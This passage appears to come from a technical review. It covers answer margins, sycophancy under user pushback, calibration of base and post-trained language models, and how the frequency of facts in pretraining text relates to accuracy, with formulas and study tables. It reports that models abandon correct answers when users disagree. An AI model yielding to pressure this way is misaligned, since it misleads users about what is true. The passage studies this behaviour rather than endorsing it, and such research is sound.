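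Larger base models had higher margins than smaller ones, but they didn't change their answers significantly less often under pressure. This is partly because pressure moved many of their answers further than it moved those of small models. After the pressure, the larger base model in a family still had the higher margin in 81% of comparisons. Counting only changed answers would miss most of the growth in margin with model size.

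Yao and colleagues found that a single sentence can be enough to cancel a typical base model's margin. "I think the answer is B" shifted the Llama-3.1 models by 2 to 4 logits and the Qwen2.5 base models by 1.4 to 2.8, about as much as many of their margins. Within a model, the shift varied by a factor of two or three at most between weakly and strongly preferred answers, while the margins differed several-fold, so the initial margin largely determined whether the model's answer changed.

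Claims from a professor also moved base models more than claims from a stranger whom the prompt described as almost always wrong. Base models and their released versions agreed on which of two types of claim had the larger effect in 196 of the study's 200 comparisons. But much of the response had little to do with trust in a source. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing, yet it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim. In base models, the professor's claim or the user's opinion added only about one logit more than that sentence did. Naming an answer in the prompt raises its probability, so even a supposedly neutral prompt can shift a margin if it mentions one of the candidates.

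After three base models had answered questions, Yao and colleagues replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without naming an alternative. They sorted the models' correct answers into fifths by original margin. The base models gave up almost none of the answers in the strongest fifth and at most 20% in each of the others, except the two weakest fifths for Qwen2.5. Released models gave up more than half of their weakly preferred answers and between 6% and 52% of their most strongly preferred ones. When the user instead named a false answer, the Llama-3.1 base model switched to it about half the time, regardless of its original margin.

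These results don't show that base models generally keep their answers when users push back. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 741 checkpoints of 30 models and usually found that models yielded to users before post-training. They wrote the assistant's first answer themselves, using each of two verdicts in turn, and most of their questions were about the morality of an action. A model may have had no preference for the verdict they wrote for it. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B already had a 46% chance of dropping that verdict when the user said something irrelevant, close to the 50% expected if the verdict made no difference. Yao and colleagues instead challenged correct answers that the models themselves preferred.

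Training data that resembles conversation could also explain some of the disagreement. Instruction data entered Olmo 3 7B's training corpus at the start of midtraining, and within 2,000 steps the extra share of verdicts that an opposing opinion overturned rose from 0.24 to 0.59.

### Does a larger margin prevent answer changes?

Gupta and colleagues found that a model's margin before pressure only moderately predicts whether its answer will change. They measured the margin as the probability of the correct answer minus that of the next best option, then added a cue pointing to a wrong option. In pairs of one answer that changed and one that didn't, the changed answer had the smaller initial margin 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

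Measuring the lead as a difference in probabilities may make the relation look weaker than it is. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 differ by 0.98, and probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.0001 differ by 0.9998, but in logits the leads are 4.6 and 9.2. Also, the cue doesn't always name the next best option, and different kinds of cue have effects of different sizes.

The margin that remains after the cue is much more closely related to whether the model changes its answer. Gupta and colleagues combined various checkpoints and cues into 207 conditions, and the share of changed answers in each closely followed a single curve as a function of that margin. Base and tuned models lay near the same curve, and adding model type raised the explained variance by only 0.4 percentage points. The relation is almost guaranteed, since the same output probabilities determine both the margin and the answer. The useful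 finding is that fine-tuning does not seem to change this relation.

They also tried to raise confidence directly by adding a fixed pattern to the network's internal activations. Higher confidence went with fewer answer changes in 7 of the 13 usable settings and more in the other 6. In one layer of the Gemma-2-9b base model, raising the average probability lead from 0.21 to 0.33 reduced answer changes from 70% to 55%. In the tuned version, moving confidence by 0.41 changed the rate by at most 3 percentage points. An artificial increase may also alter how the model responds to the cue, so we can't conclude from its failure to protect answers that margins formed in training are equally ineffective.

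### Margins after fine-tuning

Post-training widens the gaps between answers. Yao and colleagues compared four base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with later checkpoints, including two sets of post-trained models that started from the same Llama-3.1 base. The median runner-up gap grew by a factor of 2 to 20, depending on the model and the test. In OLMo-2, it grew at every stage of post-training. In Tülu-3, it grew during instruction tuning and preference training but stayed the same during the final stage, reinforcement learning.

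Accuracy changed much less on MMLU. It rose more on TruthfulQA, which contains questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions:

| Base model and released version | MMLU, base | MMLU, released | TruthfulQA, base | TruthfulQA, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B, Instruct | 56% | 57% | 38% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, Instruct | 64% | 67% | 41% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, Tülu-3 | 64% | 64% | 41% | 48% |
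| Qwen2.5 7B, Instruct | 71% | 71% | 62% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 58% | 58% | 39% | 54% |

In the released models, the median probability of the first choice was between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy. A typical wrong answer can therefore also have a large lead over the other choices.

The chat format contributes to the larger gaps in some models. Qwen2.5 Instruct had a gap of about 7 to 10 logits in plain text and 11 to 12 in chat, and Mistral Instruct had 5 to 8 in plain text and 14 to 16 in chat. For the released Llama-3.1, Tülu-3 and OLMo-2 models, the two formats differed by no more than 1.4 logits, so the increase in their gaps must come from the changed weights. A large base model may have a smaller gap than a small tuned one. In plain text, the gap was 3.5 logits for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 base model and 5.0 for the 8-billion-parameter Instruct model.

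*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* reports a median margin increase of 10.75 logits from base to tuned models, which is larger than many of the base margins themselves. The figure comes from 28,704 paired observations across 23 pairs of base and tuned models, but these cover only 87 distinct questions, each repeated with different false answers, kinds of pressure and models, so it might differ for another set of facts. Each model was also prompted in its usual format, which for tuned models was a chat template.

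The standard deviation of the margins was 3.9 times as large in tuned models as in base models. The median gain was 10.75 logits, or 1.10 standard deviations when the study divided each margin by the standard deviation for its own model. The typical true answer was therefore further above zero after tuning, even relative to the spread of margins within each model.

### When the base model recalls more

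Fine-tuning can also lower the probability of a correct answer. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* tested models on the areas of 100 places, with prompts such as "The total area of Vygozero is". The study sampled 8 to 12 answers to each question and counted the most common one as correct if it was within 5% of the true area. It also recorded how often at least one sample gave the correct area.

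| Model | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy, completion prompt | Correct at least once, base | Correct at least once, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27b | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Using completion prompts for both versions removes the main difference in format. The accuracies are somewhat too high because the study reported the best of several wordings, chosen on the same 100 questions, but it did this for both base and tuned models. In a wider test with six types of fact and identical procedures, both Gemma-3 models scored 0.085 points lower with the tuned weights, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mistral-Nemo scored 0.016 lower, and Gemma-2-27b scored the same. The drop therefore depends on the particular fine-tuning, and four pairs of models are too few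 to show how common it is.

The study describes the tuned Gemma model as having forgotten facts. Sampling alone can't show this, because the correct answer may remain at a lower probability. If the base model gives that answer a probability of 0.10, it has about a 65% chance of appearing in ten samples. If tuning cuts the probability to 0.01, the chance is about 10%. So when tuning makes the model more confident in a wrong top answer, the correct one can disappear from the samples even if the model hasn't forgotten it.

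Other tests favour tuned models. *ListQA* (2026) tested models on listing facts, and all three tuned models gave more correct content than their base versions, even though only the base models saw examples in the prompt. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested knowledge of real-world distributions. Tuned models did at least as well overall in every pair, sometimes because the base model had scored zero on a task. A zero may reflect difficulty with the task format more than missing knowledge. Scores occasionally fell after tuning in the DeepSeek and Gemma 3 families.

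### New factual confidence or a larger scale?

The larger margins of tuned models could mean that fine-tuning makes true answers more probable relative to false ones, which would add factual confidence. They could instead mean that fine-tuning amplifies preferences the base model already had, which would widen the margins of both true and false first choices.

Suppose a base model has margins of −3, −1, 1 and 3 on four questions, and fine-tuning multiplies all its logits by four. The margins become −12, −4, 4 and 12. The model still gets the same two questions right, and its average margin is still zero. But if we keep only the questions it gets right, the average rises from 2 to 8, which looks like the model has become much more confident in the truth. The filter in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* has this effect because it removes the questions the model gets wrong,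 where the wrong answer's lead would also have grown.

A stretch of this kind could produce the whole median increase in that study. Multiplying a margin by 3.9, the ratio between the spreads, adds 2.9 times its original size, so a base margin of 3.7 logits would grow by 10.7. A margin of 3.7 is well within the range of gaps that Yao and colleagues found in base models. Their MMLU results also fit this explanation, since the gaps grew several-fold while accuracy hardly changed.

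Stretching alone would leave the adjusted margins unchanged, but they grew by 1.10 standard deviations, so tuning must have moved the typical true answer up relative to the spread. Some of this could come from better use of lettered options, which would help a model express a preference it already had. In the study, however, the margins grew only modestly in the smallest models, even though we might expect those models to have the most room to improve at following the format.

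Stretching also can't change which answer comes first. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by 17 percentage points between the Llama-3.1 base and Instruct models, and accuracy on areas fell by 30 points between the two Gemma-3-27b versions. Fine-tuning must have reordered some answers in both cases, unless the change of format did so in the first. The rise on TruthfulQA suggests that post-training can move a model away from popular false beliefs, while the fall on areas clearly shows a correct preference weakening.

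The best evidence that much of the preference comes from pretraining is that a little fine-tuning brings it out in chat format. Gupta and colleagues trained the Llama-3.1-8B base on about 200 general examples of assistant replies, and its accuracy on test questions in chat format rose from about 3% to between 48% and 54%. Such a small, general set could hardly have taught the facts needed for the test, so the model must have learned most of them in pretraining.

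On this evidence, rescaling explains much of the increase on standard multiple-choice questions, and changes in preference explain a smaller part that varies with the model and subject. A large margin in a released model is therefore poor evidence that pretraining produced an equally large one. The base margins still need explaining, which *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* explicitly leaves outside its scope.

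## Whether a base model's confidence matches its accuracy, and why it often does

A model whose confidence matches its accuracy is wrong on 12% of the questions where it gives its top answer a probability of 0.88, so a base model can give some wrong answers a high probability without being overconfident. Base models come close to this standard on multiple-choice tests with lettered options and on short questions they answer in their own words, but they are often overconfident on tests that compare the probabilities of whole sentences.

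### How to test calibration

The experimenter records the model's confidence in its top answer to each question, sorts the questions into bins by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. Here are invented results for 1,000 questions:

| Confidence | Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 200 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
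| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 250 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 350 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which weights each gap by the share of questions in the bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (questions in bin ÷ all questions) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In the example, the expected calibration error is 0.20 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.051. Most of this comes from the top bin, where the model is overconfident.

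The ECE depends on how the questions are binned. With all 1,000 questions in a single bin, it would be 0.043, because the slight underconfidence in the lowest bin would cancel some of the overconfidence in the others. Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of predictions in each of ten bins, while Nakkiran and colleagues replace the bins with a smooth average over nearby confidence values. Because methods vary in this way, small differences between ECE figures from different studies mean little.

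A model can have a low ECE without being accurate. If it answers 40% of questions correctly and always gives a confidence of 0.40, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), reflects this problem. This model would score 0.24, where 0 is perfect and a constant confidence of 0.50 gives 0.25.

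### Why the log loss rewards honest probabilities

Suppose a model has to name the country of 1,000 little-known villages. It can tell only that the names are Spanish, so it can't distinguish one question from another. In the training text, 700 of the villages are in Spain and 300 are in Mexico. If the model gives Spain a probability of q and Mexico 1 − q, its average loss is:

L(q) = −0.70 ln q − 0.30 ln(1 − q)

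The slope of this function is −0.70/q + 0.30/(1 − q). It is zero when 0.70(1 − q) = 0.30q, which gives q = 0.70. The slope is negative below that point and positive above it, so this is the minimum.

| Probability given to Spain | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

If the model can't tell which of the villages are in Spain, it does best by giving Spain a probability of 0.70 for every village. Its top answer will then always be Spain, and that answer will be right 70% of the time.

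A loss whose average is lowest at the true probability is called a proper loss. The log loss is proper, and so is the squared difference that the Brier score uses. The plain difference between the probability and the outcome is not, because its average here would be 0.70(1 − q) + 0.30q, which is lowest at q = 1. Reinforcement learning that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one has the same effect. A model that says "Spain" with probability q scores 0.70q + 0.30(1 − q) points on average, so it scores highest by always saying "Spain".

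### Why an imperfect model can still be calibrated

This derivation assumes that the model can output any probability for any question. Real networks can't, and their training stops well short of the lowest possible loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that minimising a proper loss can fail to produce a calibrated model when the probabilities it can output are limited.

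The counterexample has two equally sized classes of points on a line. Class 0 is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and class 1 is spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, where the classes overlap, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve with the lowest loss rises steadily through the overlap, so it gives some points there probabilities well below 0.5 and others probabilities well above it, although the true probability is 0.5 for all of them. Answering 0.5 everywhere would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher loss.

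Błasiok and colleagues replace the requirement of the lowest possible loss with a weaker condition, local loss optimality. It concerns corrections to a finished model's outputs, such as changing every confidence of 0.90 to 0.70. The model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind lowers its average loss. If only 70% of the answers given at 0.90 are right, lowering those probabilities to 0.70 cuts the average loss on them from 0.76 to 0.61. If 90% of them are right, any change from 0.90 raises the loss.

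A calibrated model can still have low accuracy. Calibration only requires that its probabilities contain no error that a simple rule could fix. A large network needs little of its capacity to represent such a rule, so training should already have found it. Błasiok and colleagues present this last step as a plausible heuristic, since nobody has proved that training real networks finds every such improvement.

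The argument applies only if the loss is low on new text as well as on the training text. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was badly overconfident. Those networks fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so the training loss was no longer a good estimate of the loss on new images. Language models train on so much text, often in a single pass, that the two losses stay close. Nakkiran and colleagues add that language model developers monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers often kept training as long as the number of errors fell.

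Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general bound on calibration error. For the log loss, the error is at most the square root of half the amount by which the best correction would reduce the loss. If no correction can reduce the loss by more than 0.005 per answer, the error is at most 0.05. But correcting an error of 0.05 may reduce the loss by as little as 0.005, so the pressure to remove it is weak. Training should therefore eliminate large calibration errors more reliably than small ones.

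### Results with lettered options

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that T5 and other models of the time were poorly calibrated on question answering. Phrasing each candidate answer in several ways and adding retrieved evidence improved their calibration.

Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues used the lettered format and found good calibration in Anthropic's base models, which had 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt, and it was good even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration considerably worse. Kadavath and colleagues considered it crucial to list the options in the prompt, since the probability would otherwise be split among different wordings of the right answer.

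The same study found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked miscalibrated, but that a single adjustment to the temperature, a number that divides all the logits before softmax, corrected much of the miscalibration on several tests. This fits the evidence that post-training largely rescales preferences from pretraining. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), which became a standard reference for this contrast, found that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the post-trained model was less so.

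The contrast also holds in newer open models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured ECE on MMLU for six base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which they prompted both in plain text and in a chat template:

| Model | Base accuracy | Base ECE | Tuned ECE, plain text | Tuned ECE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
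| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised the calibration error by 0.131 and the chat template added another 0.027, so most of the increase came from changes to the weights. Calibration depends little on accuracy. For example, the Gemma 3 4B base model got about half the questions wrong, yet its calibration error was close to that of the much more accurate Llama models.

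These figures make the models look somewhat better calibrated than a test of top answers would, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues count the probability of every option as a separate prediction. Suppose a model answering four-option questions puts 0.90 on its top answers and 70% of them are right, a gap of 0.20. The other three options share a probability of 0.10 when they should have 0.30, so each is off by about 0.07, and the average gap over all four options is 0.10. An ECE of 0.103 could therefore mean that Gemma 3 27B's confidence in its top answers was off by about 0.2.

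A base model can have well-calibrated letter probabilities and still be poorly calibrated when it generates a confidence estimate as text. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues prompted the same six base models for a percentage, the ECE was between 0.17 and 0.52. With P(True), which uses the probability of the word "true", it was between 0.02 and 0.19.

### Calibration of answers in the model's own words

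The answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single token, such as "B", and the training loss depends directly on the probability the model gives each token. When a model answers in its own words, its confidence in "Paris" is spread over the many sentences that give that answer, and the loss doesn't group sentences by meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues still found that base models are usually calibrated on semantic confidence, the share of sampled answers with the most common meaning.

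They explain this by extending the argument about simple corrections. Suppose that a model is right only 60% of the time when its semantic confidence is 0.70. It could reduce its loss by making every wording of its favourite answer less likely. But a language model writes one token at a time, so it has to apply this correction from the first token. The correction takes the form:

new probability of a token ∝ old probability × [1 + (e^τ − 1) × g]

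Here g is the probability that the answer will have the favoured meaning if this token comes next, and τ is the size of the correction in logits. Lowering the probability of the favoured meaning from 0.70 to 0.60 requires τ = ln(0.60/0.40) − ln(0.70/0.30) = −0.44, so e^τ is 0.64. If the favoured answer is Paris, the token "Paris" has g = 1, and the correction multiplies its old probability by 0.64. For "Rome", g is 0 and the factor is 1. An opening such as "It's" commits the model to neither city, so g is still 0.70 and the factor is 0.75.

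To make this correction, the network needs a good estimate of g before it settles on any wording. Semantic calibration therefore requires a model to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, though it needn't know which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no correction of this type would help, and that a small added circuit can make the correction if it has access to g. They assume, without a full proof, that pretraining finds every correction that is easy for the network to learn.

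Three predictions follow:

- Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly.
- Post-training with objectives other than the log loss can break calibration.
- Written-out reasoning can break it even in base models, because a model often can't predict its answer until it has worked through the problem.

The researchers tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments with Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The factual questions came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and SimpleQA, a set of questions chosen because earlier OpenAI models found them hard. The mathematics problems came from GSM8K, which covers school mathematics, and OpenMathInstruct-2, which consists mostly of competition problems. Each prompt contained five solved examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, written-out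 reasoning. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and, for the factual questions, used another language model to group the answers by meaning.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on all four datasets when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. This is most striking for SimpleQA. To be calibrated on questions that it mostly gets wrong, a model has to vary its answers from one sample to the next, so that even the most common one has a small share. The results for two models on OpenMathInstruct-2 show the size of the differences between set-ups. The numbers are smoothed calibration errors, on the same scale as ECE:

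| Model and answer style | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Base, phrase | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, written-out reasoning | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Post-trained, phrase | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, sentence | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, written-out reasoning | 0.126 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.95 is possible only if a model gives the same answer almost every time and is almost always wrong. Base models that write out their reasoning are instead underconfident. On GSM8K, for instance, the most common answer was nearly always right, but many individual attempts reached different answers, so the semantic confidence was too low.

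The paper also tests the explanation more directly, by training a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's own answers to GSM8K problems. Where the add-on predicted this distribution well, the model was also well calibrated. Answers were hard to predict and badly calibrated when the models wrote out their reasoning, and when the smallest model answered in sentences. This is good evidence for the proposed condition, though it comes from one model family and one mathematics dataset.

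Model size made no visible difference to how well calibrated base models were when they answered questions directly. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but that may be because they used lettered multiple-choice questions, a format that small base models often can't use.

The theory applies to questions that resemble the training text, where the usual continuation is also the right answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect the theory to fail on TruthfulQA. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on that benchmark, but they gave the model lettered options. A model may therefore be calibrated when the true answer is listed next to the popular one and still be overconfident when it has to produce an answer itself.

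### How post-training disturbs calibration, and how base models can repair it

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B-v0.1: the base model, the same model after supervised fine-tuning on example responses, and the fine-tuned model after direct preference optimisation. The preference-optimised model was badly calibrated, while the other two were much better. The theory predicts this result because supervised fine-tuning keeps the log loss and preference optimisation doesn't.

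Other results show that continuing to train with the log loss is not enough to preserve calibration. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, tested OLMo-2 on TriviaQA after each stage of post-training and found that every type of post-training damaged its calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) also found that supervised fine-tuning could change calibration substantially, even from one pass over the data to the next. The log loss favours calibrated probabilities on the fine-tuning data, but that dataset can be small and unlike the questions in a later test. Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the damage to reinforcement learning in an earlier version of their work, but to instruction-tuning procedures in general in the ICLR 2026 version.

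Tuning does not always make calibration worse, either. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, compared 15 base models with their tuned versions on about 420 general-knowledge questions. Tuning worsened many of their measures when the models chose from options, but improved some of them when the models answered freely.

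Tan and colleagues used base models to correct the confidence of post-trained ones. The post-trained model answers a question, and the confidence is the average probability that the matching base model assigns to the answer's tokens, given the question. This requires no labelled answers. On TriviaQA it cut the ECE from 0.173 to 0.031 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 0.212 to 0.027 for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and from 0.341 to 0.112 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Over five datasets, the error was on average 43% lower than with the best other method that used no labels. A version that needs less compute uses a learned linear map to estimate the base model's final internal state from the post-trained network's, without running the whole base model. It reduced the error by 35%.

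These large improvements suggest that the base model's better-calibrated signal can still be recovered after post-training. But on SQuAD, another set of questions, the errors after correction were still between 0.21 and 0.32. Averaging probabilities over tokens probably contributes to these errors. If a base model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.40 and then "Darwin" 0.98, the average is 0.69, but the probability of the whole name is 0.39. The base model is also scoring an answer that another model chose. The remaining error is therefore weak evidence about how well the base model's confidence matches the accuracy of its own answers.

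### Why some tests find overconfidence

In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion. They tested 29 models on BEAR's 7,731 facts and found that most of the models were overconfident. For each fact, they wrote one sentence per candidate answer, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". They summed the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each sentence, used softmax to turn the totals into shares, and took the largest share as the model's confidence.

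The following results are for four base models and RoBERTa-large, a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. The error measure works like ECE, with an equal number of predictions in each bin:

| Model | Accuracy | Error, one wording | Error, averaged over five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 16% | 0.299 | 0.116 |
| OPT 6.7B | 43% | 0.154 | 0.024 |
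| Gemma 2B | 50% | 0.113 | 0.032 |
| Gemma 7B | 62% | 0.077 | 0.042 |
| RoBERTa-large | 21% | 0.441 | 0.144 |

The worst figures came from the masked models, all eight of which had errors of at least 0.40 with one wording. These models aren't trained to give a probability for a whole sentence, so the experimenters constructed a substitute by hiding each word in turn. The masked models were also less well calibrated than next-token models of similar accuracy. OPT 125M, a next-token model, and RoBERTa-base, a masked one, both answered about 16% of the questions correctly, but their Brier scores averaged over wordings were 0.130 and 0.162. Another 11 of the 29 models were instruction-tuned. The claim that most pretrained models are overconfident therefore covers many models that aren't base models in the sense used here, but the OPT and Gemma results show that base models can be overconfident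 too.

Calibration error also depends on the number of answer options, especially in small models. Kissling and colleagues took relations with 60 possible answers and varied how many the model had to choose from. In next-token models below 1 billion parameters, adding options substantially reduced the error because average confidence fell faster than accuracy. The effect was weaker in larger models, where the error stopped changing after about 15 to 20 options. This is why the same model can have very different calibration errors on two tests. OPT 6.7B had an error of 0.154 on BEAR but 0.323 on a test called FACTOR, which has only four options.

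A short list can't be the whole explanation, because MMLU also has four options and base models do well there. The more important difference is probably how the experimenter obtains the confidence. In the lettered format, the prompt contains all the candidates, and the model divides its probability between them. In Kissling and colleagues' test, the model scores each sentence separately, without the alternatives in the prompt. A preference for common names or familiar phrases then affects the scores, and softmax turns even a modest difference into a large share. A sentence that scores 3 logits above three equally scored rivals gets a share of 0.87, even if its lead has nothing to do with the fact.

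The closed list also removes any answer that isn't on it. Suppose a model gives Afghanistan a probability of 0.04 and Iran 0.01, and spreads the rest over other answers. Its confidence in Afghanistan is 0.04 when it answers freely, but 0.80 when these are the only two options. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory covers only the model's most probable answer. They argue that it is too much to expect the entire distribution to be calibrated, so the ratio between two unlikely answers may be quite wrong.

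Averaging over five wordings brought the errors of the larger base models down to 0.02 to 0.04. Much of the overconfidence may come from relying on one sentence, but the method also lowers confidence by design. It counts any wording that produces a different answer as zero, and when wordings disagree, it selects the answer from the wording with the lowest confidence. Almost any reduction would improve an overconfident score, so this result can't show how much of the error is due to wording.

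The two sets of findings are compatible. Base models are usually calibrated when their confidence is measured on the choice they are making, whether between visible letters or between answers in their own words. When an experimenter renormalises their sentence probabilities over a short list, those probabilities can rank facts usefully without being calibrated. Running the same base models on the BEAR facts in all three formats would help check this.

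### Why a confident answer can still be wrong

Calibration is measured across a set of questions. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.95, about five of them are wrong, and those five have the same confidence as the other 95. *DiCal* (2026), which proposes another method for correcting post-trained models, warns against treating calibrated confidence as a guarantee that an answer is correct.

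Perfect calibration also allows a few large margins in favour of false answers. If a calibrated model answers questions with only two possible answers and its first choice always leads by 2 logits, its confidence is 0.88, so the truth margin is +2 on 88% of the questions and −2 on the other 12%. If the lead is always 5 logits, the truth margin is still −5 on about 0.7% of the questions.

Errors can also cluster by subject. Suppose a model answers 500 questions about capitals and 500 about minor politicians, all with a confidence of 0.80, and gets 95% of the first group and 65% of the second right. It is right 80% of the time overall, so it is perfectly calibrated across all 1,000 questions, but it is overconfident on the ones about politicians. Splitting the questions by subject, or by how often each fact appears in the training text, would reveal the problem.

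## Counting how often a fact appears and relating the count to confidence

Base models answer questions about common facts much more accurately than questions about rare ones. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) reports that BLOOM-176B, an open model, got about 25% of trivia questions right when around ten documents in its training text mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. Later studies found the same pattern with other models, languages and ways of counting. Most of these studies recorded only whether the answer was right, so it is less clear that confidence also rises with the count.

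### How to count a fact

The experimenter starts with a list of facts, such as (Dante, born in, Florence), and builds a search index of the training text to look up pairs of names without rereading the whole corpus. For each fact, the experimenter counts the documents that contain both names, takes the logarithm of the count and compares it with the model's accuracy or margin. Counts range from one to millions, and on a logarithmic scale a rise from 10 documents to 100 is equal to a rise from 1,000 to 10,000.

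Every way of counting has its own errors:

| Count | Main errors |
|---|---|
| Mentions of the subject alone, or of the object alone | Gives no information about whether the text connects the two |
| Documents that contain both names | Includes documents that never state the fact; misses other names for the same thing |
| Sentences that contain both names | Misses facts spread over two sentences, or sentences with "he" in place of the name |
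| Documents with both entities, found by an entity linker | Includes wrong links and documents that never state the fact |

An entity linker is a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database, so that "Florence" and "City of Florence" count as the same place. Kandpal and colleagues ran one on 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

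Counts of the subject alone and of the answer alone both correlate with accuracy, but Kandpal and colleagues found that the correlation disappeared among questions whose subject and answer shared fewer than five documents. The simpler counts probably seem to work because famous people and places share documents with almost everything. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) also found that the joint count of subject and answer predicted how a network represents a relation internally better than either single count did.

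A document that mentions Dante and Florence may not say that Dante was born there. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 trivia questions. Only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. The overcount doesn't change the correlation if the same share of matches states each fact, because the logarithm of every count is then too high by the same amount. It distorts the correlation when the share varies, for example because texts on all sorts of subjects mention a country and its capital together, while a footballer and his or her birthplace rarely appear together except in a biography.

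Including an entity's aliases in a count finds more of its mentions but can also pick up unrelated text. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, accepted "Boeing" as a match for "Boeing Commercial Airplanes", since a search for the full name alone would miss most sentences about the company. But "us" is a listed alias of the United States, and counting it would add a huge number of irrelevant sentences. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, used GPT-4.1 to remove such aliases before counting mentions of 2,000 entities in Olmo 3's 7.4 trillion training tokens.

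When the training text isn't public, researchers often use counts from another source. Another large corpus works reasonably well for ranking facts by frequency. When Kandpal and colleagues counted the same questions in five corpora, the rank correlations between the counts were 0.87 to 0.97. Wikipedia page views are less reliable. Their rank correlation with mentions in the Olmo corpus averaged 0.76, but Mozafari and colleagues had selected only the most and least frequent entities of each type, so any measure that separates famous names from obscure ones would correlate well. The correlation was 0.41 among the frequent entities alone and 0.10 among the rare ones.

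### How accuracy changes with the count

Kandpal and colleagues tested BLOOM and GPT-Neo models of many sizes, with four solved examples in the prompt. In every model, accuracy rose with the number of shared documents on two sets of questions. Difficulty in understanding the questions is unlikely to explain this, because people given the relevant Wikipedia text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest shared documents.

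Christoph and colleagues had more control over the training text. They trained eight small models, with four different architectures, on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested them on the facts in BEAR. For each fact they counted the sentences that contained both names. They then fitted a curve for the probability that a model recalls a fact with a count of x:

F(x) = 1 − (L₀ + x₀ ÷ (1 + x)^α)

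L₀ is the error rate that no amount of text would remove, which they estimated as zero. The value of x₀ was 0.88, and α measures how quickly a model benefits from more sentences. For two models with the LLaMA architecture, α was 0.103 and 0.120, which gives these probabilities:

| Sentences with both names | 208 million parameters | 360 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
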